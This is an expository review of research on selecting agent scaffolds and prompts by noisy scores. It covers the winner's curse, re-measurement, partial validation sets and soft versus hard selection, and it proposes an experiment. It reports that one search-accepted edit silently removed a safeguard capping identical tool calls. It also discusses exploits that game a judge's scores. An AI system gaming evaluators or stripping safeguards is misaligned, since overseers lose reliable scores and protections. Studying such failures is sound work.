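A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the code, prompts and tools around a model that works as an agent. Testing one is slow and noisy, because each task may take dozens of steps. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a search that proposes two edits to a scaffold in each round. The agents planned trips, and a program scored the plans from 0 to 1. The search ran each candidate four times on 48 tasks, then measured the accepted scaffold again before the next round.

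In three rounds with the smaller of two models, accepted edits scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search chose them, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when re-measured. The final scaffold still outperformed the original on 72 held-out tasks, scoring 0.297 compared with 0.164. With the larger model, re-measurement barely changed the scores of the first two accepted edits and raised the score of the third, so the drop varies a good deal.

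Re-measuring matters because later candidates have to beat the accepted score. In an earlier search without this step, one lucky result set the standard too high, and the search then rejected eight candidates in a row. The score also didn't reflect the harm from one accepted edit, which silently removed a safeguard in the original scaffold that limited identical tool calls to 20. A probability cap would limit how often selection returns such an edit, but re-measuring the score would not.

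*Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) measured how well scores from part of a validation set rank candidates. A language model wrote 60 scaffolds for text classification, and the search estimated each one's score from about a fifth of the 130 validation examples. The researchers later scored all 60 on the full set. The candidate with the highest estimate ranked 12th on the full set, scoring 51.3% against 54.7% for the best. When the estimates used only 7% of the examples, the correlation between the estimated and full rankings fell from 0.62 to 0.13.

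The candidate ranked 12th was probably closer to the best than the scores suggest, because the best candidate's 54.7% is the highest of 60 noisy scores. On separate test data, searches that used a fifth of the examples averaged 49.3%, and searches that used all of them averaged 48.6%. The partial estimates changed with each round's sample, which may have reduced overfitting to the validation set.

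Some evidence suggests that stronger optimization overstates scores more. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on high-scoring regions, in searches for reward functions to train agents rather than for pipelines. CMA-ES had the higher top score, 0.707 against 0.610, but all its finalists scored lower when the researchers retested them with new random seeds. The random-search finalists all scored higher, and the best of them then led by 0.632 to 0.596. The winner's curse explains the lower scores but not the higher ones, so the new seeds may also have differed in difficulty.

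A search may not be worth running even if it produces a real gain. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) summarizes a study of scaffold searches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The searches gained little on held-out tasks and did no better than running the original agent more times for the same cost.

### A test that would settle the question

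No published experiment appears to compare quantilized or softmax selection with hard selection for the final choice of pipeline configuration. The experiments described earlier test these rules on a different problem, choosing among answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), for example, discusses softmax selection only for that purpose.

The nearest work randomizes which candidates to test rather than which one to select. In *MESH-Harness*, Shang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built scaffolds from interchangeable parts and used past scores to decide which combinations to test. Choosing the combinations at random instead lowered the final test score by 7.5 points. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, by contrast, randomly choosing which prompts to validate worked about as well as using a trained predictor. Both methods returned the top scorer, so neither result shows how a softer final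 choice would perform.

Other searches deviate from selecting the top-scoring candidate without using random draws. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a language model ran the whole search and scored its best prompt a second time, which lowered the result by 4.2 points. On another task, the model submitted a new prompt combining lessons from throughout the search, although a simpler prompt was among the best on validation. The model made that choice using its own judgement, with no probability cap.

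An older precedent comes from hyperparameter tuning, the choice of settings for training a model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes a 1997 proposal by Ng to choose the configuration at a certain percentile of the validation scores instead of the best one. Suppose an engineer always takes the fifth best of 50 independent drafts. If no scores tie, this rule has a cap of about 10.2, close to the cap of 10 for a random pick from the top five. If 1% of drafts are exploits that always score highest, the fifth-best rule returns one only about 0.015% of the time, because the batch must contain at least five exploits. The random pick returns one up to 10% of the time. However, the fifth-best rule has a lower expected percentile, 90 against 94, and it would do badly if the exploits scored near the 92nd percentile.

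Existing data could answer part of the question. In the GEPA experiments, Hu and Tang recorded held-out scores for the returned prompt and the five prompts with the next-highest validation scores. Averaging these six scores would give the expected result of picking one of the prompts at random. Miyai and colleagues have both estimated and full scores for all 60 scaffolds. The error in both datasets is mainly random, so the theory predicts that soft selection would do worse than picking the top scorer.

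A decisive test also needs a flawed evaluator. Researchers could ask a proposer for 400 ticket-classifier prompts in separate, identical calls and keep that pool fixed. They would score every prompt twice, once with an exact check of the labels and once with a judge model that rates the explanations. They would then measure true quality on 600 hand-labelled tickets, with reviewers looking for harm that neither score measures. With these results saved, they could draw thousands of random batches from the pool and apply each selection rule without scoring any prompt again.

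The rules should have equal budgets, for example 3,200 scored runs each:

| Rule | How it uses 3,200 runs | Probability cap |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 50 drafts on 64 tickets | 50 |
| Random pick from the top five | 50 drafts on 64 tickets | 10 |
| Best of 10 | 10 drafts on 320 tickets | 10 |
| Re-measure the top five and keep the best | 50 drafts on 48 tickets, then five on 160 new ones | 50 |

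Soft best-of-n would be a fifth entry, with its temperature fixed on separate data so that the researchers cannot pick a favourable one afterwards. The comparison should cover average true quality, the worst 5% of outcomes and how often each rule returns an exploit. The researchers could also sample exploits from the pool more or less often, varying their frequency from 0.1% to 10% without writing new prompts. They would need at least ten pools, from different proposers and tasks, because even thousands of batches from one pool provide evidence about only one proposer.

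Re-measuring the top five should beat the random pick under the exact check. If it also wins under the judge when exploits appear as often as proposers naturally produce them, hard selection with better measurement is the better default for ordinary pipelines. If the random pick wins under the judge, comparing it with best of 10 would show whether it has any benefit beyond that of a smaller batch with the same cap. A search that runs in rounds would need its own experiment, because its caps multiply across rounds and its later drafts depend on earlier scores.
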